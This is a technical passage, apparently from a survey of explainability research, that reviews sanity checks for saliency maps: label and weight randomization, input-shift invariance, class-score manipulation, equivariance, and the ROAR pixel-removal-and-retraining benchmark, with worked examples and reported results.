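*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* keeps the multiplication but makes the classes compete for pixels. A pixel keeps its score for the chosen class only if that score is positive and higher than for any other class, or negative and lower than for any other class. Otherwise the score is set to zero. The paper tested this on an AlexNet that had fitted shuffled MNIST labels with more than 98 percent accuracy. A handwritten 3 was still visible in the ordinary gradient times input map, but not in the competitive version.

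Part of this success comes simply from removing pixels. If the scores for $k$ classes are arbitrary, the chosen class has the highest or the lowest score for a pixel with probability $1/k$ each, so it keeps about $2/k$ of the pixels. The paper puts the share at $1/k$, which counts only one of these cases. With ten classes, the filter deletes about four fifths of the digit. According to the paper's theory, competition does less damage when the chosen class scores well above the others. A network that has memorized its training images gives such high scores on them, so the 3 might well reappear there.

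### What the shuffled network still learns

One reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper was not fully convinced by the test. The reviewer argued that the features that help a network classify an image might also help it memorize the image, in which case some similarity between the maps would be correct. The reviewer still hoped to see a difference, and still wanted a thorough discussion of the test after the authors replied.

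In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) study the covariance matrices of the data and of the first-layer weights. The data's principal components, which are the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix, are uncorrelated patterns of variation in the images. After training on random labels, the first-layer weights have the same principal components as the data.

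The proof is for normally distributed inputs centered on zero and uses symmetry. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be an input's coordinates along two principal components, and let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the corresponding coordinates of a trained first-layer weight vector. Reverse the sign of $x_1$ in every training image. The new dataset is exactly as probable as the old one, and the labels can't reveal the change because they have nothing to do with the images. If the initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction, the same reversal leaves them equally probable too. Training on the reversed data from the reversed starting point leads to $(-w_1, w_2)$ instead of $(w_1, w_2)$, so the two outcomes are equally likely. Therefore

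$$\mathbb{E}[w_1 w_2] = \mathbb{E}[-w_1 w_2] = 0$$

and the weights, like the data, have no correlation between the two directions.

The argument fails with true labels, because reversing $x_1$ may turn the images labeled "cat" into something that no longer looks like a cat. But Maennel and colleagues found the same alignment on CIFAR-10 with true labels. They attribute this to a patch of 3 by 3 pixels containing almost no information about the label of the whole photograph. The two networks in a label randomization test therefore probably have similar collections of filters in their first layers, even if no two filters match.

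The filters that a network's early layers learn from random labels are useful for learning real ones. Maennel and colleagues built filters for three convolutional layers from the statistics of the data alone, and these worked as well as filters copied from a network trained on random labels. After 100 training steps on real CIFAR-10 labels, a network that started with the filters built from data statistics had a test accuracy of 40 percent, compared with 31 percent for one that started with ordinary random weights. The later layers of a network trained on random labels specialize in the memorized examples, and under some training settings many of their units stop responding to new images.

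A faithful map may therefore keep similar outlines after label shuffling, because networks trained on true and shuffled labels can respond to the same strokes and edges. The evidence for a particular class should still change, because the later layers of the shuffled-label network connect those strokes to arbitrary labels. The similarity of the early layers may also explain why Guided Backpropagation does badly, since its map depends mostly on those layers.

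### How much change is enough?

The test requires a second training run, and any second run changes the maps somewhat. Two networks trained on the same true labels end up with different weights if they start from different random values. A low similarity between the normal and the shuffled network may reflect only this variation. The relevant quantity is the difference

$$D = \mathrm{sim}(E_{\text{true}}, E'_{\text{true}}) - \mathrm{sim}(E_{\text{true}}, E_{\text{shuffled}})$$

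where $E_{\text{true}}$ and $E'_{\text{true}}$ are the maps of two networks trained separately on the true labels. A method with similarities of 0.2 and 0.2 appears to pass the ordinary test, but $D = 0$, so there is no sign that its maps depend on the labels. A method with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 looks worse, yet its maps do respond to the labels.

Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) report most of the numbers needed for such a comparison in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*. They trained 20 networks, five for each of four architectures, to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the back of the eye. They compared nine attribution methods by dividing each image into seven regions and recording what share of the strongest highlights fell in each region.

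All nine methods passed the weight randomization test, with rank correlations of at most about 0.25. For the label test, Sigut and colleagues changed the labels of half the training images. With two classes of nearly equal size, a full shuffle would also make about half the labels wrong. In this test, Guided Backpropagation and Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that uses masked copies of the image instead of gradients, had median correlations near or above 0.5 on ResNet-50 and Xception, with Guided Backpropagation reaching 0.75 in one case. Sigut and colleagues discarded both methods, so the label test revealed a problem that the weight test had missed. However, the networks all started from ImageNet weights, which probably made the maps more alike than in the 2018 experiments.

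For the other seven methods, Sigut and colleagues also compared correctly trained networks of the same architecture, each trained on a different selection of the data. On VGG-19 and Inception v3, the median correlations were mostly between 0 and 0.25. Since attributions from two correctly trained networks were barely correlated on these architectures, a low correlation with the mislabeled network is weak evidence in favor of a method. The comparison left out the two discarded methods, so their $D$ is unknown.

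*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) proposes a criterion for methods that attach an uncertainty to each score. The uncertainty must be higher for the network trained on random labels. This criterion specifies the direction of the change, so it needs no threshold for similarity.

### A different ranking on brain scans

The 2018 ranking of methods doesn't hold everywhere. In *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) ran both randomization tests on networks that identify from a brain scan what a person is doing or feeling, such as moving the tongue or looking at faces. Across three datasets, they found that the gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did better overall than Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP, though they also describe Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT as performing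 well.

Their use of mutual information to measure similarity explains part of the reversal. Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one map from the other, whether or not the relation is linear. If every score in a map changes sign, the old map can still be recovered exactly from the new one, so the mutual information stays high. Sign changes therefore do little to lower the similarity scores of methods that multiply by the input.

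Guided Backpropagation may have done well because the networks were small. Thomas and colleagues considered networks with only 4 to 32 filters per layer, each covering a small cube of the scan. Nie and colleagues had shown that Guided Backpropagation needs many filters to reproduce its input accurately. With so few filters, it may reproduce the scan too poorly for its maps to stay similar after the network is retrained on random labels.

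### Cost and later use

Unlike the weight test, the label test needs at least one more training run. Zhang and colleagues found that fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones, with the same learning rate schedule. The test is therefore practical wherever training the original network took little compute. Regularization can prevent a network from fitting random labels, as weight decay did with their AlexNet. An experimenter who turns off weight decay for the shuffled labels should also retrain the normal network without it, or the difference in weight decay alone may change the maps.

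Many applications have stayed small. *GAM* (2021) concludes that a new attribution method passes based on example maps from LeNet-5, a small network for MNIST digits. In 2026, papers such as *Playing the network backward* and Zimmermann and Loho's used the weight test to check new attribution methods. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* limited even that test to four chest X-rays per network because it was so demanding.

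Researchers still shuffle labels to check the model itself. *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026) describes a network that predicts people's scores on a mental rotation task from brain scans. When the scores were shuffled, the network's error kept falling on the training data but rose toward chance level on new people. *A cloud-based miniscope for neurosurveillance of brain health and disease* describes a similar check, with three separate shuffles, on a network that predicts the behavior of mice from their brain activity. These checks show that a model's accuracy depends on real labels, but they don't test whether its attribution maps do. Once networks have been trained on shuffled labels, producing their attribution maps takes almost no extra computation.

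A milder version of the test would shuffle only some of the labels. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with partly random labels and found that test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels rose, although the networks always fitted their training data perfectly. If a method's maps reflect the relation between images and labels, they should differ more from the original maps as test accuracy falls. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* calls for less disruptive checks of this kind because both existing tests severely damage the network.

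## Shifting the input without changing the prediction

A method fails the randomization tests if its map stays the same when it should change. The input invariance test of Kindermans and colleagues checks for the opposite error by adding a constant to the input data, an ordinary preprocessing step that should not change the map. For example, one developer may store pixel values from 0 to 1 and another from −1 to 0, and their networks can still make the same prediction for every picture.

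Let $m$ be a fixed vector, with one entry per pixel, that the experimenter adds to every image. A first-layer unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ originally receives $w \cdot x + b$. Kindermans and colleagues keep the weights and change the bias to $b - w \cdot m$. For the shifted image, the unit then receives

$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b$$

Every first-layer unit has the same activation as before, and so does every unit above it. If $f$ is the original network and $f'$ the adjusted one, then $f'(x + m) = f(x)$ for every image $x$. A small change to a pixel has the same effect in both networks, so their gradients are equal too.

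A fully connected first layer can cancel the shift exactly. A convolutional layer applies the same bias at every position, so it can cancel a uniform shift but generally not a pattern such as a checkerboard. Even for a uniform shift, it has to pad the image with the shifted value instead of zero.

The linear model $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ shows what can go wrong. Shifting each feature by −1 moves the input to $(0, 0)$. Since $w \cdot m = -2 + 1 = -1$, the bias rises from 0 to 1 to offset the shift, and the output is still 1.

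| Method | Original model | Shifted model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, reference input (0, 0) in both models | (2, −1) | (0, 0) |

Integrated Gradients still satisfies completeness when its attributions are all zero. The input now equals the reference input, so there is no difference in output to distribute, and the whole output of 1 comes from the bias.

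### Results on handwritten digits

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then adjusted a copy of the network to take pixel values from −1 to 0. Both networks were 98.3 percent accurate.

The gradient, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet each produced the same maps for both networks. PatternNet estimates from the training data which input pattern drives each unit, and uses these patterns in place of the weights in the backward pass. The table shows the results for methods that divide the output among the pixels. In the checkerboard test, $m$ was an image of checkered boxes instead of a single number.

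| Method | Uniform shift | Checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Map changed | Map changed |
| LRP | Map changed | Map changed |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference input | Map changed | Map changed |
| Integrated Gradients, darkest-pixel reference input | Same map | Map changed |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |

The uniform shift changes the white strokes from 1 to 0 and the black background from 0 to −1. Gradient times input therefore gives the white strokes no score and moves all the attribution to the background and the gray edges, although the network computes exactly what it did before.

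The darkest-pixel reference input is a uniform image filled with the lowest value in the dataset. When every pixel drops by 1, the lowest value also drops by 1, so $x - x'$ stays the same. But a uniform image can't match a shift that varies across pixels, such as a checkerboard. In the linear model, suppose both features range from 0 to 1 and the shift is $(0, -1)$. The input $(1, 1)$ becomes $(1, 0)$, the lowest value in the data becomes −1, and the reference input becomes $(-1, -1)$. Integrated Gradients then returns $(4, -1)$ instead of $(2, -1)$. On MNIST, the checkered boxes appeared in the maps.

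SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it averaged. This follows from its definition, because adding the same noise to the original and shifted images leaves them differing by exactly $m$.

Passing this test is weak evidence in a method's favor. The gradient, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet pass because they use only weights, patterns and the on-off states of units, which are the same in both networks by construction. Guided Backpropagation passes even though its map hardly depends on the upper layers. An edge detector would also pass the uniform shift, because the differences between neighboring pixels stay the same.

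Kindermans and colleagues add that these three methods lose their guarantee when two networks make identical predictions but have different weights. This is true of Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet but not of the plain gradient, because two networks that give equal class scores for every input must have equal gradients, whatever their weights.

### A cat in the map

Kindermans and colleagues also showed that someone who controls the preprocessing can choose what the map displays. Let $\hat{s}$ be the desired map for a particular image $\hat{x}$. The required shift, with the division done pixel by pixel, is

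$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f / \partial \hat{x}} - \hat{x}$$

The shifted image is then $\hat{s}$ divided by the gradient. The shift doesn't change the gradient, so multiplying the two gives exactly $\hat{s}$. In the linear model at $(1, 1)$, a manipulator who wants the map $(0, 5)$ needs the shift $(-1, -6)$. The input becomes $(0, -5)$ and the bias becomes −4. The output is still 1, but gradient times input now assigns all the attribution to $x_2$.

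For $\hat{s}$, Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat. They limited each pixel's shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 to keep the digit visible; without this limit, the map would have shown only the cat. Even with the limit, a cat was visible in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with both reference inputs. A person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues worry more about audio and language models, where a false explanation would be harder to recognize.

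No cat appeared in the PatternAttribution map. This method doesn't multiply by the input. It multiplies each weight by an entry of a vector $a$, which describes how the inputs vary together with the unit's output $y$ across the training data. For a linear unit,

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{w \cdot \mathrm{cov}[x, y]}$$

Adding a constant to $x$ doesn't change covariances, so $a$ stays the same for any shift. If the two features in the linear model are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $a = (0.4, -0.2)$ and the scores are $(0.8, 0.2)$ before and after the shift.

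The argument is weaker for units followed by a ReLU. For these units, Kindermans and colleagues replace the covariance with $\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]$, where $\mathbb{E}_+$ averages only over inputs that activate the unit. A shift adds $m(\mathbb{E}_+[y] - \mathbb{E}[y])$ to this expression, which is not zero if the unit is sometimes inactive. The maps would still be identical if both networks used the same precomputed vectors. Replacing $\mathbb{E}[y]$ with $\mathbb{E}_+[y]$ would make the shift cancel exactly.

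### Should the reference input move too?

If the encoding of every image changes, the encoding of the reference input that represents "no information" should change too. Zero is black on the scale from 0 to 1 but white on the scale from −1 to 0, so keeping the reference input at zero means comparing the digit with a white image instead of a black one. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, calls the comparison between the zero and darkest-pixel reference inputs unfair because only the darkest-pixel one shifts with the data. When Tan shifted the zero reference input by the same uniform amount as the images, the maps agreed.

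The objection is correct for every constant shift. If the reference input becomes $x' + m$, the factor $x - x'$ is unchanged. Every point on the path also moves by $m$, and the adjusted network has the same gradient there as the original network had at the old point. Therefore

$$E'_{\text{IG}}(x + m;\; x' + m) = E_{\text{IG}}(x;\; x')$$

In the linear model, moving the reference input to $(-1, -1)$ restores the scores $(2, -1)$. The same correction removes the checkerboard and the cat from the attribution maps.

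Tan nevertheless reports that a cross-shaped shift changed the map even when the reference input moved with it. This contradicts the algebra, so the cause is probably in the implementation, perhaps a bias that did not fully cancel the shift. To explain the result, Tan compares how uncertain the networks are about uniform images and finds that the cross-shaped shift distorts the curve. But a uniform image in the shifted encoding corresponds to a picture with a cross in the original encoding, so the two curves describe different pictures and the difference between them is irrelevant to Integrated Gradients.

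Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved the underlying theorem before the test existed. Their proof, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, covers a family of methods that includes the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing rule, which Integrated Gradients applies to neural networks. They call the property Affine Scale Invariance, and it covers changes of unit as well as shifts. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, illustrate it with a model that uses temperature, where the attribution should not depend on whether the temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

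Suppose that the model's output is 0.9 times the temperature in Celsius, and that the reference input is the freezing point of water:

| | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 20 | 68 |
| Gradient | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 18 | 34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 18 |

The gradient fails here too. If another feature has a gradient of 0.7, switching to Fahrenheit moves temperature from first to second in the ranking. The gradient passed the 2017 test because that test only shifted the inputs. This failure matters more for tables that mix ages, incomes and temperatures than for images, whose pixels normally share one scale.

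Integrated Gradients fails because of a setting, the choice of reference input. Gradient times input and LRP have a more serious problem, because their formulas fix the reference at zero. A user can subtract a different reference from the input before multiplying, but the result is a different method.

The test can't be used to choose between reference inputs that pass it. Black and white reference images both pass if they move with the data, but they produce different maps. The average training image also passes for every constant shift, since it moves by exactly $m$, and it produces a third map. In the original linear model, the reference input $(0, 0)$ gives the attribution $(2, -1)$, and the reference input $(1, 1)$ gives $(0, 0)$.

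Affine Scale Invariance doesn't settle the choice either, although it helps to single out Integrated Gradients among attribution methods. Some of these methods accumulate gradients along a path from the reference input to the input without reversing direction in any feature. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), Integrated Gradients is the only one of them that both satisfies Affine Scale Invariance and treats interchangeable features equally. Sarpong and Commey point out that such results still build in assumptions, because each fixes the class of methods in advance. The results also all take the reference input as given.

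Researchers have proposed several ways to choose it:

- Sundararajan and Najmi suggest matching the reference input to the purpose of the explanation. For a rejected loan application, it could have the same age as the applicant, so that only features the applicant can change receive scores. Where no single choice is compelling, they suggest averaging over randomly drawn reference inputs.
- Tan proposes the input about which the network is most uncertain. This input moves with the data automatically, provided that the search for it isn't limited to uniform images.
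- Kindermans and colleagues note that normalizing the data before attribution can cancel the shift. Subtracting the average training image, for example, turns the zero reference input into that average. They caution that normalization won't handle every other transformation.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* treats the reference input as a hyperparameter that the user has to choose, and concludes that it is still difficult to compare the choices quantitatively.

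### Adding one function to every class score

A map can also change while the input and the predicted probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $h(x)$ to the score of every class. The added function cancels in the softmax probability $p_i$ of class $i$, whose original score is $S_i$:

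$$p_i = \frac{e^{S_i(x) + h(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x) + h(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}}$$

However, the gradient of the class score changes from $\partial S_i / \partial x$ to $\partial S_i / \partial x + \partial h / \partial x$. Because $h$ can be any differentiable function, the new map can show almost anything.

Suppose a model gives two classes the scores $2x_1 - x_2$ and 0. At $(1, 1)$, the probability of the first class is 0.73 and the gradient of its score is $(2, -1)$. Adding $10x_2$ to both scores changes the gradient to $(2, 9)$, so $x_2$ now ranks first, but the probabilities stay the same at every input. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on an altered convolutional network. The heatmaps based on class scores were strongly distorted, while those based on probabilities stayed the same.

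Whether this is a fault of the method depends on what counts as the model's output. If it is the class scores, the two networks compute different functions and their maps should differ. If it is the probabilities, the gradient of a class score partly reflects something that has no effect on the prediction. Most users want to know why a network chose one class over another, and for that question the criticism is sound. The problem can also arise without a malicious developer, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities. The loss is therefore the same for every $h$ and doesn't directly constrain which $h$ the network learns.

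Changing the reference input can't solve this problem, but explaining a different quantity can. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) shows that gradients of the probabilities are unaffected by $h$. They have a drawback when the network is confident. With two classes,

$$\frac{\partial p_1}{\partial x} = p_1 (1 - p_1)\, \frac{\partial (S_1 - S_2)}{\partial x}$$

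At a probability of 0.999, the factor in front is about 0.001, so the map nearly vanishes. The gradient of the difference $S_1 - S_2$ avoids both problems, since $h$ cancels and no small factor scales the gradient down. With many classes, the user has to choose which alternative to compare with. This makes the question more precise, such as why the model predicted "junco" rather than "robin".

Srinivas and Fleuret then ask why gradient maps of ordinary networks look sensible if the training loss permits almost any gradient. They hypothesize that $e^{S_i(x)}$ is a rough model of how likely the image $x$ is among images of class $i$. Adding $h$ changes which images are likely overall but not which class fits an image best. On this view, a gradient map shows what would make the image more typical of its class, which may differ from what distinguishes that class from the others.

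They tested the hypothesis with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An extra training term brought the network's implicit model of the images closer to the real data. The gradient maps became more structured and scored better as explanations, and making the implicit model worse had the opposite effect. The term that improved the maps also lowered accuracy from 78.01 to 72.20 percent. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but this term also smooths the network, which could improve the maps by itself.

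Tests that delete pixels and record the drop in a class score have the same weakness, since the drop includes the change in $h$. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

### Symmetries that the model already has

Some networks need no adjustment because their architecture makes them ignore certain transformations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) extends input invariance to such networks. One example is a heartbeat classifier that gives the same prediction when the recording starts at a different point in the cycle. If the recording shifts by half a second, the attribution map should keep its scores but shift by half a second too, a property called equivariance.

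For a set $G$ of transformations $\tau$ that leave the prediction unchanged, they measure it as

$$\mathrm{Equiv}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{\tau \in G} \cos\big(E(\tau x),\; \tau E(x)\big)$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity. A value of 1 means that the map always moves with the input.

They prove that the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients reach 1 if the transformations only rearrange the features and leave the reference input unchanged. Moving images sideways leaves a black reference image unchanged but alters a training photograph used as the reference. As with constant shifts, the factor $x - x'$ has to transform with $x$.

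Crabbé and van der Schaar ran the test on heartbeats, molecules, 3D shapes, film reviews and images. GradientSHAP and Feature Permutation repeatedly failed it. Shifting a Fashion MNIST picture of a T-shirt left the network's output probability exactly the same but changed the GradientSHAP map. Crabbé and van der Schaar blame the random reference inputs that both methods use. Some of the change may be variation between runs, since new random draws would alter the map even if the picture hadn't moved. Running each method twice on the same picture would measure this variation.

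The results were less clear for networks that are only approximately invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar tracked a network whose predictions stayed almost the same under rotations and reflections throughout training, but whose gradients lost their equivariance. Convolutional networks that had learned to ignore sideways shifts by training on randomly shifted images showed a similar gap.

This gap doesn't prove that the gradient is unfaithful, because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes. For example, $0.001 \sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.001 of zero, yet its slope ranges from −1 to 1. A faithful map of slopes should show that difference. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore warn against assuming that a method's maps will be as stable as the predictions of an approximately invariant model.

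## Removing the top-scored pixels and retraining

A map can pass the randomization and invariance tests and still highlight the wrong pixels. A more direct check is to delete the pixels that the map scores highest and measure how much the network's accuracy falls. If those pixels mattered, deleting them should lower accuracy more than deleting others. The occlusion test that Binder and colleagues compared with weight randomization works this way.

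A photograph full of gray holes resembles nothing in the training data, so the network may fail because it has lost information or because it was never trained on such images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the effect of unfamiliar images can be in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, an early version of their benchmark paper. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in every ImageNet picture with the mean color. A network that was 76.68 percent accurate on intact pictures fell to 0.5 percent, barely above guessing among 1,000 classes. But a new network, trained from scratch on pictures damaged in the same way, reached 63.53 percent. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the pictures, and the first network lost about 63 of the 76 points because it had not been trained on damaged images.

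ROAR replaces the top-scored pixels with the mean color and retrains the network on the modified images, so the network can learn that this color carries no information.

### The procedure

1. Train a network on the intact images and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Choose a removal fraction $t$. In each image, replace the highest-scored share $t$ of the pixels with the mean color.
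3. Train a new network of the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over several training runs.
5. Repeat for other removal fractions, other attribution methods and the control rankings.

Let $A_t(E)$ be the accuracy of the retrained network when method $E$ chose the pixels to delete. Lower is better, and a method beats the random control $R$ at fraction $t$ if

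$$A_t(E) < A_t(R)$$

ROAR can only compare rankings with each other at the same removal fraction, because nobody knows how far accuracy should fall when, for example, half the pixels are missing. The maps all come from the original network and stay fixed across retraining runs.

### Sixteen features with a known answer

Hooker and colleagues first tried the test on artificial data. Each example has 16 features, generated as

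$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}, \qquad y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $z$, $\eta$ and the 16 entries of $\varepsilon$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The vectors $a$ and $d$ are the same for every example, and only the first four entries of $a$ are not zero. Four features therefore vary with the label, while all 16 share the noise $\eta$.

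Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and compared the correct ranking of its features, a random ranking, and the reverse of the correct ranking, which is the worst possible one. The reversed ranking removes the 12 uninformative features first. With retraining, accuracy under this ranking did not fall until 75 percent of the features were gone, which is when the informative ones start to be removed. Without retraining, accuracy fell much earlier. One reviewer of the paper summarized the result by saying that only ROAR ordered the rankings correctly.

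An example with three features shows why. Let $x_1 = 2z + \eta$, $x_2 = z + \eta$ and $x_3 = \eta$, each with a little independent noise. The best linear model is $x_1 - x_3$, which subtracts the shared noise $\eta$ and leaves $2z$. If we set $x_3$ to its mean of zero, this model outputs $2z + \eta$, which has the wrong sign in about 15 percent of cases. A model retrained without $x_3$ uses $x_1 - x_2 = z$ instead and recovers nearly all the accuracy.

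The example also shows that ROAR can give a better score to a ranking that describes the original model less well. The original model relied on $x_3$ as heavily as on $x_1$, so a faithful map should rank these two features highest. Deleting them leaves $x_2$, from which a new model can still get 75 percent of the labels right. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are deleted instead, a new model can only guess. The same problem applies to the 16 features, because a model fitted to them also uses the uninformative ones to cancel the shared noise. Their "correct" ranking reflects where the data hold information about the label, which is what ROAR detects, rather than which features the fitted model used.

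### Results on photographs

The main experiments trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs from ImageNet (1.28 million training images), Food-101 (75,750 pictures of dishes) and Birdsnap (47,386 pictures of birds). Hooker and colleagues tested 18 estimators, counting the variants of each method. They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of each image's pixels, generating 540 modified datasets, and trained five networks for every setting.

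The three basic methods were the gradient, Integrated Gradients with a black reference input, and Guided Backpropagation. SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad each combined 15 noisy maps from one of these. The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet after removing 90 percent of the pixels, where lower is better.

| Ranking | Single map | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
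| Random scores (control) | 63.53 | | | |
| Edge filter (control) | 65.94 | | | |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 70.10 | 11.09 | 10.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 69.77 | 29.41 | 25.25 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 64.93 | 15.53 | 14.93 |

All three basic methods did worse than both control rankings. The gap was much wider on Birdsnap, where removing 90 percent of the pixels at random lowered accuracy to 38.12 percent, while removing them by the basic methods' rankings lowered it only to between 56 and 60 percent.

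Hooker and colleagues write that the basic methods did worse than random at every removal fraction, but their results include a small exception. With only 10 percent of the pixels removed, Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than random scores on all three datasets. On ImageNet, accuracy after retraining was 72.29 percent, against 72.65 percent for random scores. By 30 percent, Guided Backpropagation did worse than random on all three. The gradient and Integrated Gradients did worse than random throughout. In the abstract, they claim only that many popular methods are "not better than" a random ranking.

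These differences are larger than chance variation between training runs. The five networks trained after random removal varied by 0.13 points around their average of 63.53. The differences among the best methods are less certain. In the early version of the paper, SmoothGrad-Squared scored 10.78 percent with the gradient (a spread of 7.85 points) and 17.00 percent with Guided Backpropagation (a spread of 3.45 points).

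A method can do worse than random scores without ranking pixels backward, partly because neighboring pixels share much of their information. Deleting scattered pixels therefore leaves a good deal of it in place.

### Averaging and squaring

SmoothGrad needs 15 times as much computation as a single map, but in this test it helped only Guided Backpropagation. At 90 percent removal, it made the rankings of the gradient and Integrated Gradients worse on all three datasets. On Birdsnap, accuracy after removal by the gradient rose from 56.08 to 65.02 percent with SmoothGrad.

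SmoothGrad-Squared differs from SmoothGrad only in the squaring step, so Hooker and colleagues also tested squaring without averaging. Squaring a single map ranks pixels in the same order as taking absolute values. In the early version of the paper, squaring lowered accuracy at 90 percent removal by 5.45 points for the gradient and by 8.43 points for Guided Backpropagation. This moved both methods from slightly worse than random to slightly better.

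Squaring helps because it removes the signs of the scores. Suppose four pixels have the scores 5, 1, 0 and −4. Deleting the top three by signed score leaves the pixel with −4, although it has the second-largest influence on the class score. Ranking by absolute value instead would remove that pixel and leave the one with 0. Hooker and colleagues conclude that a negative score may matter as much to a prediction as a positive one.

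But squaring and averaging together lowered the gradient's result by 56.97 points, ten times as much as squaring alone. Hooker and colleagues could not explain this. SmoothGrad-Squared is the sum of VarGrad and the square of SmoothGrad, yet VarGrad alone did better in seven of the nine comparisons at 90 percent removal. Most of the success must therefore come from the variance, which is puzzling because variance is not an obvious measure of importance. One possible explanation is that the best-performing maps lead to the deletion of compact regions, often whole objects, and that the shape of the deleted region affects the result.

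### Keeping the top-scored pixels instead

Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keep-and-retrain, in which they kept the highest-scored pixels, replaced all the others with the mean color and trained a new network. In this test, higher accuracy means a better attribution method.

Keeping the top 10 percent and removing the top 90 percent both leave a tenth of each picture. In the first case it is the highest-scored tenth, and in the second it is the lowest-scored. Setting the two ImageNet results side by side shows how well each ranking separates informative pixels from uninformative ones:

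| Ranking | Only the highest-scored tenth left | Only the lowest-scored tenth left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 63.60 | 63.53 | 0.07 |
| Edge filter | 65.79 | 65.94 | −0.15 |
| Gradient | 67.63 | 66.75 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 | 2.18 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 71.03 | 70.38 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad, gradient | 70.47 | 70.10 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, gradient | 63.25 | 11.09 | 52.16 |
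| SmoothGrad-Squared, Guided Backpropagation | 62.42 | 15.53 | 46.89 |

The results in the first column are nearly the reverse of ROAR's. Accuracy is 71.03 percent with the top tenth of pixels ranked by Guided Backpropagation, well above the accuracy with a random tenth, while the top tenth ranked by SmoothGrad-Squared does no better than a random one. The basic methods do find informative pixels, but they fail ROAR because the pixels they rank lowest are informative too, as one would expect if these have large negative scores.

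SmoothGrad-Squared excels at finding pixels that are nearly useless. ROAR tests the bottom of the ranking when it removes 90 percent of the pixels, and the top when it removes 10 percent. At 10 percent, SmoothGrad-Squared's advantage over random scores shrinks to about three points, with accuracy of 69.35 percent against 72.65 percent. Small removal fractions matter more to someone using a map to find the few most important pixels, but the methods differ least there.

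Hooker and colleagues consider keep-and-retrain easier and less useful than ROAR because it hardly separates the methods. In the early version of the paper, the best and worst methods differed by 7.08 points when 10 percent of the pixels remained, while ROAR's widest gap was 59.6 points. But a narrow range does not make the test easy. A random ranking already gives 63.60 percent accuracy and intact pictures give only 76.68, so even a perfect ranking could gain only about 13 points. The narrow range mainly shows that photographs contain much redundant information.

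### Models that ignore redundant features

Hooker and colleagues warn against using ROAR in its usual form on models that don't use some of their inputs. Suppose that features A and D carry the same information and a small decision tree uses only A. The correct ranking puts A first and treats D as irrelevant. But after A is deleted, a retrained tree uses D instead and is just as accurate. A random ranking may delete both features early and so look better than the correct one.

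Their remedy is to compute new attribution maps after each round of retraining, so that D moves to the top once A is removed. This required too much computation at the scale of their experiments, and they consider it unnecessary for linear models and deep networks, in which every feature can contribute to the prediction.

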